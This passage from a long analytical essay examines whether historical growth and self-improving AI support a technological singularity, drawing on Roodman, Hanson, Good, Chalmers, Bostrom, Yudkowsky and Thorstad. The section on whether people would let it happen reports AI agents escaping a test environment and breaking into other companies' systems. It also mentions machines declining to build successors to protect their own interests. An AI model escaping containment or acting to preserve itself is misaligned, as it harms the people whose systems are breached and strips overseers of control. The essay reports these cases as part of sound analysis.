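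### Whether growth was hyperbolic before industry

Step 5 relies on step 2, because the main reason to expect a repaired loop to accelerate growth is that the old one did. The best statistical case for step 2 is Roodman's. Earlier researchers had mostly drawn a smooth curve through the data, but Roodman built random shocks into the growth process, so that a plague or a delayed invention affects everything that follows. Roodman's preferred estimate of B, based on world output since 10,000 BCE, was 0.55 (standard error 0.05), which means that the percentage growth rate rises by about 46% when output doubles. In the fitted model, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047.

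Uniform errors in the ancient figures have little effect on the estimate. When Roodman shifted every figure up, and then down, by its margin of uncertainty, B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, and the median date between 2043 and 2050. The model fits recent history much less well. World output from 1820 to 1913 was higher than the model predicts, and since 1960 it has fallen further and further below the prediction. A curve that reaches infinity in 2047 with B at 0.55 would have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, more than twice the actual rate. The model also puts the chance that growth never explodes at about 1 in 10^69, which is more certainty than any model of human history can justify. Roodman concludes, more modestly, that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could collapse as well as explode.

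Garfinkel challenged the data themselves. Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The archaeological evidence he considered most reliable, based on radiocarbon dating, fits a hyperbola poorly, and he found almost nothing to suggest that the Industrial Revolution continued an older trend. A one-time transition from slow to fast growth explains the figures at least as well. Garfinkel also doubted that new ideas drove most growth before industrialization. Farmers cleared land, accumulated draft animals and spread existing crops, and the population surge after 1500 owed much to potatoes and maize from the Americas.

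Roodman replied to Garfinkel that evidence against a B of 1 is not evidence against hyperbolic growth. Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B was 1, as Kremer had found, which would make the growth rate rise in proportion to the size of the economy. But any B above 0 produces a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and a smaller B only delays it. Starting from growth of 3% a year, the curve reaches infinity in 33 years if B is 1, about 61 years if it is 0.55, and 333 years if it is 0.1. Garfinkel accepted Roodman's point. He had also fitted the equation to population figures up to 1700 and found that B likely lay between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range excludes Kremer's estimate but includes both exponential growth and a fairly strong hyperbola, so the early data don't show which kind of growth occurred.

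Christiano's comments on Garfinkel's essay show how much the evidence for acceleration before industry depends on the population estimate for the year 0. By the usual estimates, population grew about fivefold between the year 0 and 1700. If it had grown at the same rate during the previous 10,000 years, it would have increased 13,000-fold, which is far too much, so growth must have sped up before industry. But estimates for the year 0 could easily be wrong by half. If population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase over the earlier period, which is believable without any acceleration. Christiano conceded that the figures for the first 1,500 years were probably too poor to use. He still preferred continuous acceleration, because it is the simpler theory and because growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better.

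Holden Karnofsky had used the loop of ideas, output and people in a series of essays on why this century may be the most important in history. In *A note on historical economic growth*, he responded to the dispute by calling the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth, and said he was far from confident. That is about as much as the evidence supports, because growth certainly accelerated between 1500 and the twentieth century, but it is unknown whether it had been accelerating for thousands of years before that.

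### Growth as a series of jumps

The economist Robin Hanson had already worked out an alternative in which growth is exponential nearly all the time. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divides human history into three growth modes, each with its own constant doubling time. These are the figures for the version he preferred, which allows some transitions to be more gradual than others:

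| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 |

Each new growth mode was more than a hundred times faster than the one before. In Hanson's account, a fast-growing activity usually slows when the size of the surrounding economy limits it. Very rarely, such an activity transforms the whole economy, which then grows at the activity's pace. A new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or level of technology, which would explain why it did not start earlier.

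Hanson found a possible early sign of the industrial mode in science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. He tentatively suggested that the important change was a new way of developing and spreading knowledge through networks of specialists who read one another's work. This would make the Industrial Revolution an example of a new paradigm restarting growth. It also implies that the next paradigm might be visible for decades as a small, fast-growing part of the economy before it had much effect on the total.

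To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that it would outgrow industry by as much as earlier modes had outgrown their predecessors. In the preferred version of the model, world output would then double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. A simpler version, which adds the modes together and needs a fourth one to fit the data, gives doubling times between about two and a half weeks and four years. Possible starting dates range from 1963 to 2162. Hanson called the preferred version's forecast remarkably precise, but it rests on three earlier speed-ups, one of which is the change from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations. A small change in the form of the model can also change the forecast doubling time more than a hundredfold.

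Hanson's modes fitted the data better than a hyperbola did, with an average error of 1.7% against 10%, as expected given that they have more adjustable parameters. In the preferred version, the world was still in the middle of a slow transition, and growth should have kept rising toward one doubling every 6.3 years. According to Roodman, the latest doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. The lack of acceleration since the 1970s is therefore a problem for both theories of history.

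If jumps are nonetheless the better description, then nothing broke in 1880 or 1960, because growth is normally steady within a mode, and there was never a continuous acceleration to restart. Alexander's conclusion still holds, and in one respect it is stronger, because growth that is steady within each mode can speed up only when a new mode begins. That makes a new paradigm necessary almost by definition.

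If past growth sped up in separate jumps, we lose the reason to think that AI would be sufficient to restart the acceleration. In Kremer's model, growth accelerated for a known reason, and it is clear which missing part AI would replace. A list of past jumps doesn't identify the cause of the next one and provides only a base rate, though not a negligible one. Garfinkel accepts that, under ordinary assumptions, two past jumps would make at least one further jump more likely than not, but this gives no date. Roodman adds that a chain of exponential modes also ends in a singularity if each new mode arrives sooner and grows faster than the last.

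### Whether a new paradigm is necessary or merely sufficient

On the hyperbolic account, there is a fairly good but conditional case that machine researchers would be enough to restart the acceleration. They would restore the link from wealth to ideas, but the resulting feedback loop would not necessarily accelerate. In Kremer's model, it accelerated because each improvement in technology fed so many more people. Whether it would accelerate again depends on how many more AI researchers each round of discoveries pays for and how much harder the next discoveries are to make. Roodman's calculations suggest that a loop in which output pays for every input, including labour, could accelerate even if ideas became considerably harder to find. An economy in which AI did the research but people still did much of the other work would not meet that condition.

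The case for necessity is weaker. If the population loop caused the acceleration, breaking the loop would end the acceleration, which is what Alexander observes. But something other than a repaired loop might start it again, and showing that a repaired loop is necessary would require ruling out each alternative.

Growth might speed up again on its own. Christiano expects something close to this, with doubling times falling to ten years, then five, then two, starting in 2025, 2045 or 2075. He argues that periods of slow acceleration are common when history is measured in doublings instead of years, so the present one is unsurprising. But a commenter on his post replied that the present pause looks exceptional by this measure. World output had doubled three times since 1965, while its growth rate fell from about 6% a year to about 3.5%. In the past, three doublings had nearly always brought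 a higher growth rate. This is a good reason to think that something specific changed, and it favours Alexander's view over a simple extension of the old trend. Christiano, however, also bases his forecast on rapid progress in computing, AI and robotics.

More human researchers could also raise the growth rate. Billions of people live in countries that contribute little to research, and better schools and institutions there could increase the number of scientists several times over. This might produce decades of faster growth without any new paradigm, but growth could not keep accelerating forever because the supply of people would run out.

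Better tools for human researchers, which Kurzweil relies on, have no such limit. Computers became many thousands of times more powerful in the decades after 1960, and researchers in almost every field used them, but neither world output nor income in the leading economies returned to accelerating growth. Perhaps the tools helped with tasks that were not holding research back. A tool that did most of a scientist's thinking might restart the acceleration, but it would be hard to distinguish from a machine researcher.

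With these alternatives excluded, step 6 is reasonable for a singularity in which the whole economy keeps growing faster, but much less secure for one that begins with superhuman machines. Alexander's loop depends on the wealth of the entire world, since higher output has to fund each new generation of researchers. A company whose AI systems improve their own software may not have to wait for the world to become richer. It could go through many rounds of improvement on computers it already owns, so the broken link between wealth and population would not matter.

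## The view that self-improving AI would supply its own acceleration

I. J. Good, Vinge and their successors describe a shorter loop than Alexander's, in which better machines design better machines. The strength of the feedback depends on how much more ability the machines gain when they use each improvement to design the next one.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that a machine good enough to design a better one would set off an "explosion", after which people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. Six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good gave the full argument:

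1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

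Step 3 is fairly safe for one round of improvement, because a machine that designs better than the people who built it can build something better than they could. But Good compared the machine with individual people, and computers are designed by whole professions. A machine could out-think every living engineer and still achieve less than ten thousand of them working together. Running many copies would probably solve this, if copies were cheap. Step 4 is weaker because the first three steps leave open how large each improvement would be, yet Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. If the improvements shrink quickly enough, even an endless series of them adds up to very little.

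Good also had to explain why anyone would build such a machine. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that a machine with human intelligence was pointless, because there was an easier way to make human brains. Good replied that if engineers could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. He gave no calculation for this guess, which implies that human intelligence is only just below the level at which the explosion begins. He guessed the design more accurately, expecting a vast artificial neural network that learned by positive and negative reinforcement, which is a fair description of much of today's AI.

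### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into a formal argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). It distinguishes AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average human, from AI+, which is more intelligent than any human, and AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

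1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision not to proceed.

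Chalmers supports the first premise with two arguments. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do the same much faster. Both arguments require science to continue, but not to speed up. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years.

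The second premise holds only if people build the first AI with what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that can easily be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, since doing it better does not produce geniuses. Simulating a brain may not be extendible either, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

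Vinge allowed for routes to superhuman intelligence that improve people instead of replacing them. Chalmers accepts that enhanced brains could start an explosion by finding further enhancements, but expects living tissue to limit their speed. He thinks they would be at most a first stage before wholly artificial systems took over.

For the third premise, Chalmers imagines a chain in which each system builds a more intelligent successor. The chain reaches AI++ only if gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis and considers it the most promising target for an opponent. If AI++ requires a hundred times human intelligence and every system is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the chain gets there in 49 rounds. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on,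 intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point.

Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality is that small differences among people can have large effects. His example is that Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. This is suggestive, but Turing was a single exceptional person, chosen with hindsight, who could build on a century of mathematics. The example also concerns the step from a person to a machine, not the later steps in the chain. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his original paper had concentrated on the proportionality thesis. Thorstad and other sceptics have since challenged it directly, arguing that improvements become harder to find.

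Even if the proportionality thesis is true, it doesn't guarantee acceleration. A gain of 10% per round is exponential growth if every round takes equally long. If each round took two years, the 49 rounds would take 98 years, and intelligence would grow by a steady 4.9% a year. The percentage growth rate rises only if the gains become larger or the rounds shorter. Chalmers gets his short timescale by adding the premise that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the human brain.

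Whether the thesis is true can also depend on how intelligence is measured. If intelligence rises tenfold in each round, its logarithm rises only by a fixed amount, so the gains are not proportionate on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers therefore gives a second version of the argument that doesn't require a single measure of intelligence. It needs one ability, such as programming skill, that helps to create more of itself, and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first. Programming skill could then grow explosively even if "intelligence" didn't refer to anything in particular. But this would bring a technological singularity only if other abilities, such as skill at medical research, rose with it.

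### Effort, difficulty and returns

Chalmers's chain moves from one machine to the next and leaves out how long each step takes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), described the speed with a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort, weighted by quality, that goes into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. People supply the effort at first. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which the system itself begins to supply most of it.

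The ratio becomes a condition for acceleration once it is clear how both parts change as intelligence rises. Suppose that after the crossover, effort is proportional to the system's intelligence. The growth exponent p then depends only on recalcitrance:

| Each time intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | Growth exponent p | Result |
|---|---|---|
| doubles | 0 | the same gain every year |
| stays the same | 1 | exponential growth |
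| halves | 2 | hyperbolic growth |

On this assumption, growth becomes hyperbolic only if improvements get easier to find as the system advances, which would be unusual for a research field. Hyperbolic growth is easier to reach if effort rises faster than intelligence, perhaps because a more capable AI attracts more money and computers. If effort quadruples whenever intelligence doubles, growth is hyperbolic as long as recalcitrance less than doubles.

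A participant in *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, a LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's book, concluded that his case for a fast rise has to rest on a huge increase in effort. The participant argued that the reasons to expect low recalcitrance, or little resistance to improvement, mostly relied on resources an AI could use only once, such as spare computers and existing human writing, and that AI developers had probably used up both. This is a fair criticism, because a resource that can be used only once can produce a jump but can't sustain a feedback loop.

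*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) frames the problem as one of investment. An AI can use its ability to get more computers, faster computers or better algorithms, which increase its ability further. Whether this leads to an explosion depends on the return on each investment. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, k is the number of neutrons that each neutron leads to, on average, in the next generation. If k is below 1, the reaction levels off. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes.

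The output rose that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, from the breakdown of fission products. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of the reaction therefore depended on delay as well as on k. An AI might similarly gain a lot from designing better chips but have to wait years for a factory, while improvements to its own software would take effect almost at once.

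Yudkowsky describes what might follow from different values of the return, k. If k is below 1, results rise only with the logarithm of effort, and a million copies of John von Neumann would achieve little more than one copy. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, a view Yudkowsky attributes to Hanson. If k is well above 1 even without slow investments such as factories, a single AI could pull far ahead of everyone else.

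Yudkowsky expects high returns, partly because of human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it might have if each improvement in brains were far harder to find than the last. He admits that this version of the argument is greatly oversimplified. It is evidence about what Bostrom calls recalcitrance, but only up to the human level, and it leaves open how hard improvements become beyond that. It also cannot show how strong the feedback would be, because early humans did not redesign their own brains.

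Neither writer shares Good's assumption that the loop can begin only once a machine surpasses people at everything. Natural selection produced human beings although it could not write a computer science paper, so a fairly unintelligent process can design something highly intelligent if it searches for long enough. Yudkowsky infers that an AI less capable than human computer scientists might start an explosion by trying many more ideas and using each success in its next search. But self-improvement can also stop almost immediately. An optimising compiler, which makes other programs run faster, can be run on its own code, but repeating this does not produce an explosion.

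### Faster thinking and better thinking

AI research could advance because machines think better, think faster or grow in number. Chalmers counts only better thinking as a rise in intelligence. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter examined the difference more closely in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), which imagines a society of simulated minds inside a computer that keeps getting faster.

If everything in the simulation speeds up equally, its inhabitants notice nothing, because their clocks speed up too. People outside notice at first, and they can record events and replay them in slow motion, but they fall further and further behind. Eventually the activity inside may look to them like random noise, as perfectly compressed data does. Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened at all if nobody on either side experiences one.

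This puzzle is more serious for an intelligence explosion than for a technological singularity. People outside the research experience progress in calendar time, so a thousand years of ordinary research completed in one year would transform their lives even if no researcher had become cleverer. For this to happen, the results would have to reach them in a usable form, and the research would have to depend mainly on thought, unlike clinical trials.

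More thinking of the same quality may also bring diminishing returns. Yudkowsky points out that when a fixed chess program gets exponentially more computing power, its search depth grows only linearly, and its Elo rating seems to do the same. The returns look steeply diminishing in Elo points but far better in odds of winning, because the Elo scale is logarithmic and every 400 points multiply a player's odds by about ten. Chess shows why the choice of scale, which troubled Chalmers, matters in practice. It cannot settle how strong the feedback in AI research would be, because playing better chess doesn't help a program write a better chess program.

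### Stagnation before the first capable machine

If machine research supplies the acceleration, the rest of science only has to advance far enough to produce the first machine that can keep the self-improvement going. Yudkowsky states this view most clearly. He distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a general speed-up of technology or the economy, and is inclined to doubt that the speed-up would happen without the explosion. If human brains stayed as they are and nothing smarter came along, he could imagine the twenty-first century bringing roughly as much technological change as the twentieth. His forecast could therefore still hold after a century without acceleration, unlike Kurzweil's, which depends on a trend that was already accelerating.

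Past advances such as agriculture, science and computers increased what people could do, but none let researchers enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make the equivalent changes to itself, and each improvement could help it make the next. If that difference is as important as Yudkowsky believes, economic history contains no example of this loop and is a poor guide to its strength. For the same reason, history can't be used to show that the loop works, so the case has to rest on evidence about AI research.

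Slow progress before the first capable machine would still delay a singularity. If building that machine requires a fixed amount of further knowledge, halving the rate of progress doubles the wait. Chalmers allowed centuries for this stage, so even a long stagnation would be compatible with his argument. As in Vinge's forecast, progress must not fade too early, but science does not have to speed up before anyone can build the machine. Alexander's claim that a singularity needs a new paradigm is then almost trivially true, because the machines are the new paradigm and nothing else has to change before they arrive.

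How visible the acceleration would be to outsiders depends on whether AI improves itself within one project or across many. In the version Yudkowsky favours, one project makes a basic discovery, keeps it secret and pulls far ahead, so productivity in the rest of the economy could look flat until very late. In Hanson's version, many AI projects trade improvements with one another, and the acceleration spreads through the economy as it happens. Yudkowsky conceded that the rapid progress of open-source chess programs, which share their methods, had made Hanson's version more plausible to him.

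### Whether people would let it happen

Chalmers divides defeaters into unfavourable circumstances, such as disasters and shortages of energy or money, and a lack of motivation, and thinks the second kind is more likely. People might be reluctant to build AI+, or governments might prevent it. The machines might also decline to build successors, because their designers made them that way or because they saw a threat to their own interests. Good had come across a science-fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He answered that the machine could still improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

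Hutter agrees that unwillingness is the most likely defeater but does not think it very likely, because societies find it hard to resist technology and market forces. Yudkowsky sets the question aside to avoid a circular debate in which one side dismisses the danger because regulators would stop it, then dismisses the need for regulators because there is no danger. He adds that nobody has a reason to slow self-improvement unless it might otherwise be fast.

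In 2026, many people who build AI said that it might speed up its own development. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", published in July, stated that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance beyond human understanding or control. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatures from employees of these companies. Every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research, though they did not ask for a pause.

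Chalmers had heard the same worry years before at West Point. Staff and cadets agreed that the United States would not block the creation of AI or AI+, because that would only make a foreign power more likely to create it first. A company can still stop for a while, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused its model training after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into other companies' systems.

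Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development in September. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed, while President Trump dismissed the idea. Amodei published a second essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* (2026), he proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successors. Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the plan, reports that the company already waits 14 days before using new frontier models in such research, except for work on safety.

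Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a reactor. A control rod lowers k by absorbing neutrons, but a wait lengthens each round without changing its return, so it acts more like the late neutrons in Fermi's pile. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow at most four to six rounds a year, however fast the machines could think. If each round raised capability by 10%, capability could grow by at most 46% to 77% a year. If each round doubled it, capability could still grow 16-fold to 64-fold a year. The rule would stop growth from accelerating through ever shorter rounds, but it would not prevent an intelligence explosion if the gain from each round was large.

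Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further and ban superintelligent AI permanently. An effective ban would be a defeater in Chalmers's full sense. Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Chalmers doubted that anyone could keep up such prevention indefinitely.

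## The view that diminishing returns will prevent a singularity

Some sceptics think no ban or waiting period will be needed to hold back an intelligence explosion, because self-improvement will slow down by itself. Thorstad makes the most careful case for this. He grants, for the sake of argument, that "general intelligence" is a meaningful idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he doubts that growth will then stay fast until machines are as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, as the idea of an intelligence explosion requires. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under eighteen months.

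Thorstad regards this as an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and gives four further reasons to expect a slowdown. He does not say that a singularity is physically impossible. He called the growth assumptions "implausible" in a 2022 working paper and "undersupported" in the published 2024 version, which relies more on the burden of proof.

### Harder problems and fixed limits

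Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the United States, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Stricter approval rules explain part of that decline, but returns have also fallen in other fields. Rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Computer chips kept to Moore's law until 2014 only because much more research went into them. Nicholas Bloom and other economists estimate that this research effort had grown eighteenfold since 1971.

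Thorstad accepts that machines might learn faster and remember more than human researchers, but argues that the shortage of easy discoveries comes from the problem itself and so would remain whoever does the research.

The next reason is bottlenecks. If machines make the steps that take up nine-tenths of a process's time instantaneous, but the remaining steps stay as slow as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Thorstad expects mining, factory construction and power generation to be slow steps. In the comments on Harris's summary of the paper, one reader objected that AI developers can often work around a shortage. If they lack data, they can design algorithms that need less of it or use computers to generate more. That is a good reply for data, but it doesn't help much with building a factory. A tenfold speed-up would still bring a decade of progress every year, but it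 would be a single jump rather than continuing acceleration.

Physical and financial limits also apply. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across, that chips overheat, and that new factories cost billions of dollars. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that computing power per dollar rises about 1.5-fold a year, spending on AI hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Multiplied together, these give roughly tenfold growth a year in "effective compute", which counts a better algorithm as if it were extra hardware. Spending can't keep rising at this pace, since it would grow almost ten-thousandfold in a decade. But on these figures, the financial limit alone would not end rapid growth. If spending stopped rising, effective compute would still grow about 4.5-fold a year until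 the other two sources slowed as well.

### How much more computing power achieves

Thorstad's last reason is that performance lags far behind hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. His main evidence comes from Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, who collected decades of records from five fields:

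| Field | Gain associated with ten times more computing power |
|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points |
| Go | 246 Elo points |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| Three-day weather forecasts | Error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit |
| Oil exploration by BP | Drilling success rate higher by 43 percentage points |

In each field, exponential growth in computing power went with roughly linear growth in performance. The protein-folding result rests on only five systems, and the drilling result on one company, after the researchers set aside three others they had planned to study. The chess record is much better, covering 1957 to 2019, when computing power rose about a hundred-millionfold. Thompson and colleagues warned that such gains become hard to afford once computing power stops getting cheaper, because exponentially more computing then costs exponentially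 more money.

However, these measures could hardly have shown exponential growth for long. Protein scores cannot exceed 100, nor success rates 100%, and forecast errors cannot fall below zero. Elo ratings have no ceiling, but they are logarithmic. In chess, the 242 points gained from ten times the computing power multiply a player's odds of winning by about four. That is still a diminishing return, but a much milder one than "exponential effort for linear gains" suggests.

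Thorstad asks his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially. Genewein and colleagues respond in part by pointing to AI tests on which scores have recently risen faster than linearly over time. They consider the relation between computing power and ability unsettled, and say that ability could grow linearly, exponentially or anywhere in between.

### Whether Chalmers and Bostrom assume what they need to prove

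Given these obstacles, Thorstad looks for evidence of sustained growth and finds that its leading defenders mostly assume it. Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis, that smarter systems are proportionately better designers, is the contrast between Turing and an average person. Thorstad answers that this is a single data point from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but designed no computers. These objections undermine Chalmers's evidence but do not show that the thesis is false.

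Bostrom offers more detail. Thorstad finds some of it, such as an AI that improves by reading the whole Library of Congress, plausible but far too weak to cause an explosion. Other parts, such as a single clever insight that produces superintelligence, restate the hope without giving evidence for it.

Bostrom also argues from history that if computers doubled in capacity every eighteen months under constant research effort, then their recalcitrance (the effort needed for each unit of improvement) must have fallen in proportion to their growth in capacity. His growth curve is hyperbolic because it assumes this proportional fall. Thorstad replies that chip research effort grew eighteenfold, so the evidence points to rising recalcitrance.

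Thorstad is right that each doubling has taken more research effort, but his conclusion does not follow for hardware. Moore's law implies about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, so the last doubling added around a million times as many transistors to a chip as the first. If it took eighteen times the research, the effort per added transistor still fell more than 50,000-fold. Bostrom's assumption therefore needs only a modest correction if progress is measured in transistors. If intelligence instead rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of transistors, recalcitrance rose eighteenfold and Bostrom's argument fails. Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore depends mainly on the claim that performance improves more slowly than hardware.

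### Linear science and the complexity brake

Two earlier essays apply diminishing returns to science as a whole. In *The Singularity is not coming*, François Chollet (2012) argued that scientific understanding grows roughly linearly even though the resources put into it grow exponentially. The number of scientists rose about tenfold every fifty years in the twentieth century, yet Chollet's impression was that physics advanced no further between 1940 and 1990 than in the fifty years before. He later added a note that a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen supplied the data.

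To explain the pattern, Chollet simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and a random effort requirement between 0 and 100. Researchers arrived one at a time, and each used 100 units of effort to make the most valuable set of remaining discoveries they could. On average, the first researcher collected 801 points of value, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concluded that science becomes exponentially harder, so an exponentially growing workforce makes only linear progress.

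His numbers do not support that conclusion. In an exponential decline, each researcher's total would be smaller than the previous one's by the same factor, but here the totals shrink by a factor of 2.6 and then by only 1.3. The running totals are 801, 1,111 and 1,357, close to 801 times the square root of the number of researchers. The set-up implies that this pattern continues until researchers have collected about two-thirds of all the value in the field. Until then, four times as many researchers achieve twice as much, so if the workforce grows exponentially, progress also grows exponentially, at half the rate.

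In a second model, an AI rewrites its own code. It works faster as it learns, but each discovery helps only a fixed fraction as much as the one before, so the gains add up to a finite total and its speed levels off. Chollet acknowledges that this follows if there is a limited amount to discover about intelligence, and that progress could look exponential for a while if many large discoveries remain. He also says progress could be linear or better if the AI receives exponentially more computing power, which AI companies have been supplying.

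Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves made a related argument about the brain in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They wrote that each advance in understanding a natural system tends to reveal more that needs explaining, which demands more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. They called this the "complexity brake". They also held that nobody could write the software for a singularity without a deep scientific understanding of human thought. Kurzweil's date of 2045 would therefore require a massive acceleration of brain science, which they thought the brake made unlikely. They still accepted that a singularity might happen one day.

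AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* objects that the essay gives too little evidence about rates of progress to show that science will miss a particular date. *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011) instead attacks the essay's premise, arguing that engineers could scan and simulate a brain without understanding it. Developers have since avoided the complexity brake another way, by training large neural networks on human writing and other data. The resulting systems do much intellectual work, although nobody fully understands either the brain or the networks. Allen died in 2018, before most of this happened. The essay was wrong about what it takes to build capable machines, but a complexity brake could still slow efforts to improve them.

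### Whether rising difficulty rules out acceleration

In a blog post about his paper, Thorstad claimed that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, "the pace of doubling will steadily slow", even if AI does all the research. This is a mistake because the pace also depends on how fast research effort grows. The paper itself avoids the mistake, which a reader pointed out in the discussion under *Summary*, an online digest of the paper.

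Suppose that whenever AI systems double in ability, they supply twice as much research effort, and that the first doubling takes twelve months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much effort as the one before, the next takes nine months and the one after that just under seven. Progress accelerates even though each step is harder. If each doubling needs three times as much effort, the next two take 18 and 27 months, and progress slows. Both cases have diminishing returns, but progress still accelerates if the effort needed grows by less than a factor of two with each doubling. One defender of the paper, commenting on Harris's summary, agreed that diminishing returns are not a decisive obstacle, and said that they only require believers in a singularity to argue for stronger growth assumptions.

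The historical record fits this reading. Moore's law continued as research became harder because research effort kept pace, and the same holds for the linear scientific progress Chollet describes. Chip research effort rose eighteenfold over 21 doublings, so each doubling took only about 14% more effort than the last. Economists can therefore accept that ideas become harder to find and still build models in which growth explodes. *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition for explosive growth and finds that automating research offsets diminishing returns and also lets advances in one field help others more.

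All of this assumes that better AI supplies proportionately more research, so the gap between hardware and performance matters again. In *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to Thorstad and other critics, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson assume that research effort rises in proportion to effective compute, because twice the computing power can run twice as many AI researchers. A reader objected that AI systems need exponentially more computing power for linear gains in accuracy, and that identical copies are worth less than different people. Kirk-Giannini answered that copies would work on many tasks in parallel instead of performing one task more accurately. He imagined copying Ava, a talented engineer. Her copies would start with the same ideas but could retrain, whereas a company that keeps hiring from a limited pool has to accept weaker candidates. The reader thought this would work for a few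 copies, but that a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all her blind spots.

The reply about parallel work is partly convincing. Most of the figures from Thompson and colleagues concern one system performing one task, and a laboratory can divide its work in ways that a chess program cannot divide a move, so the chess and protein figures are probably too pessimistic. But some research has to happen in sequence, and a thousand copies may pursue the same wrong idea, so the assumption that research output grows in full proportion to the number of copies is probably too generous when that number is very large.

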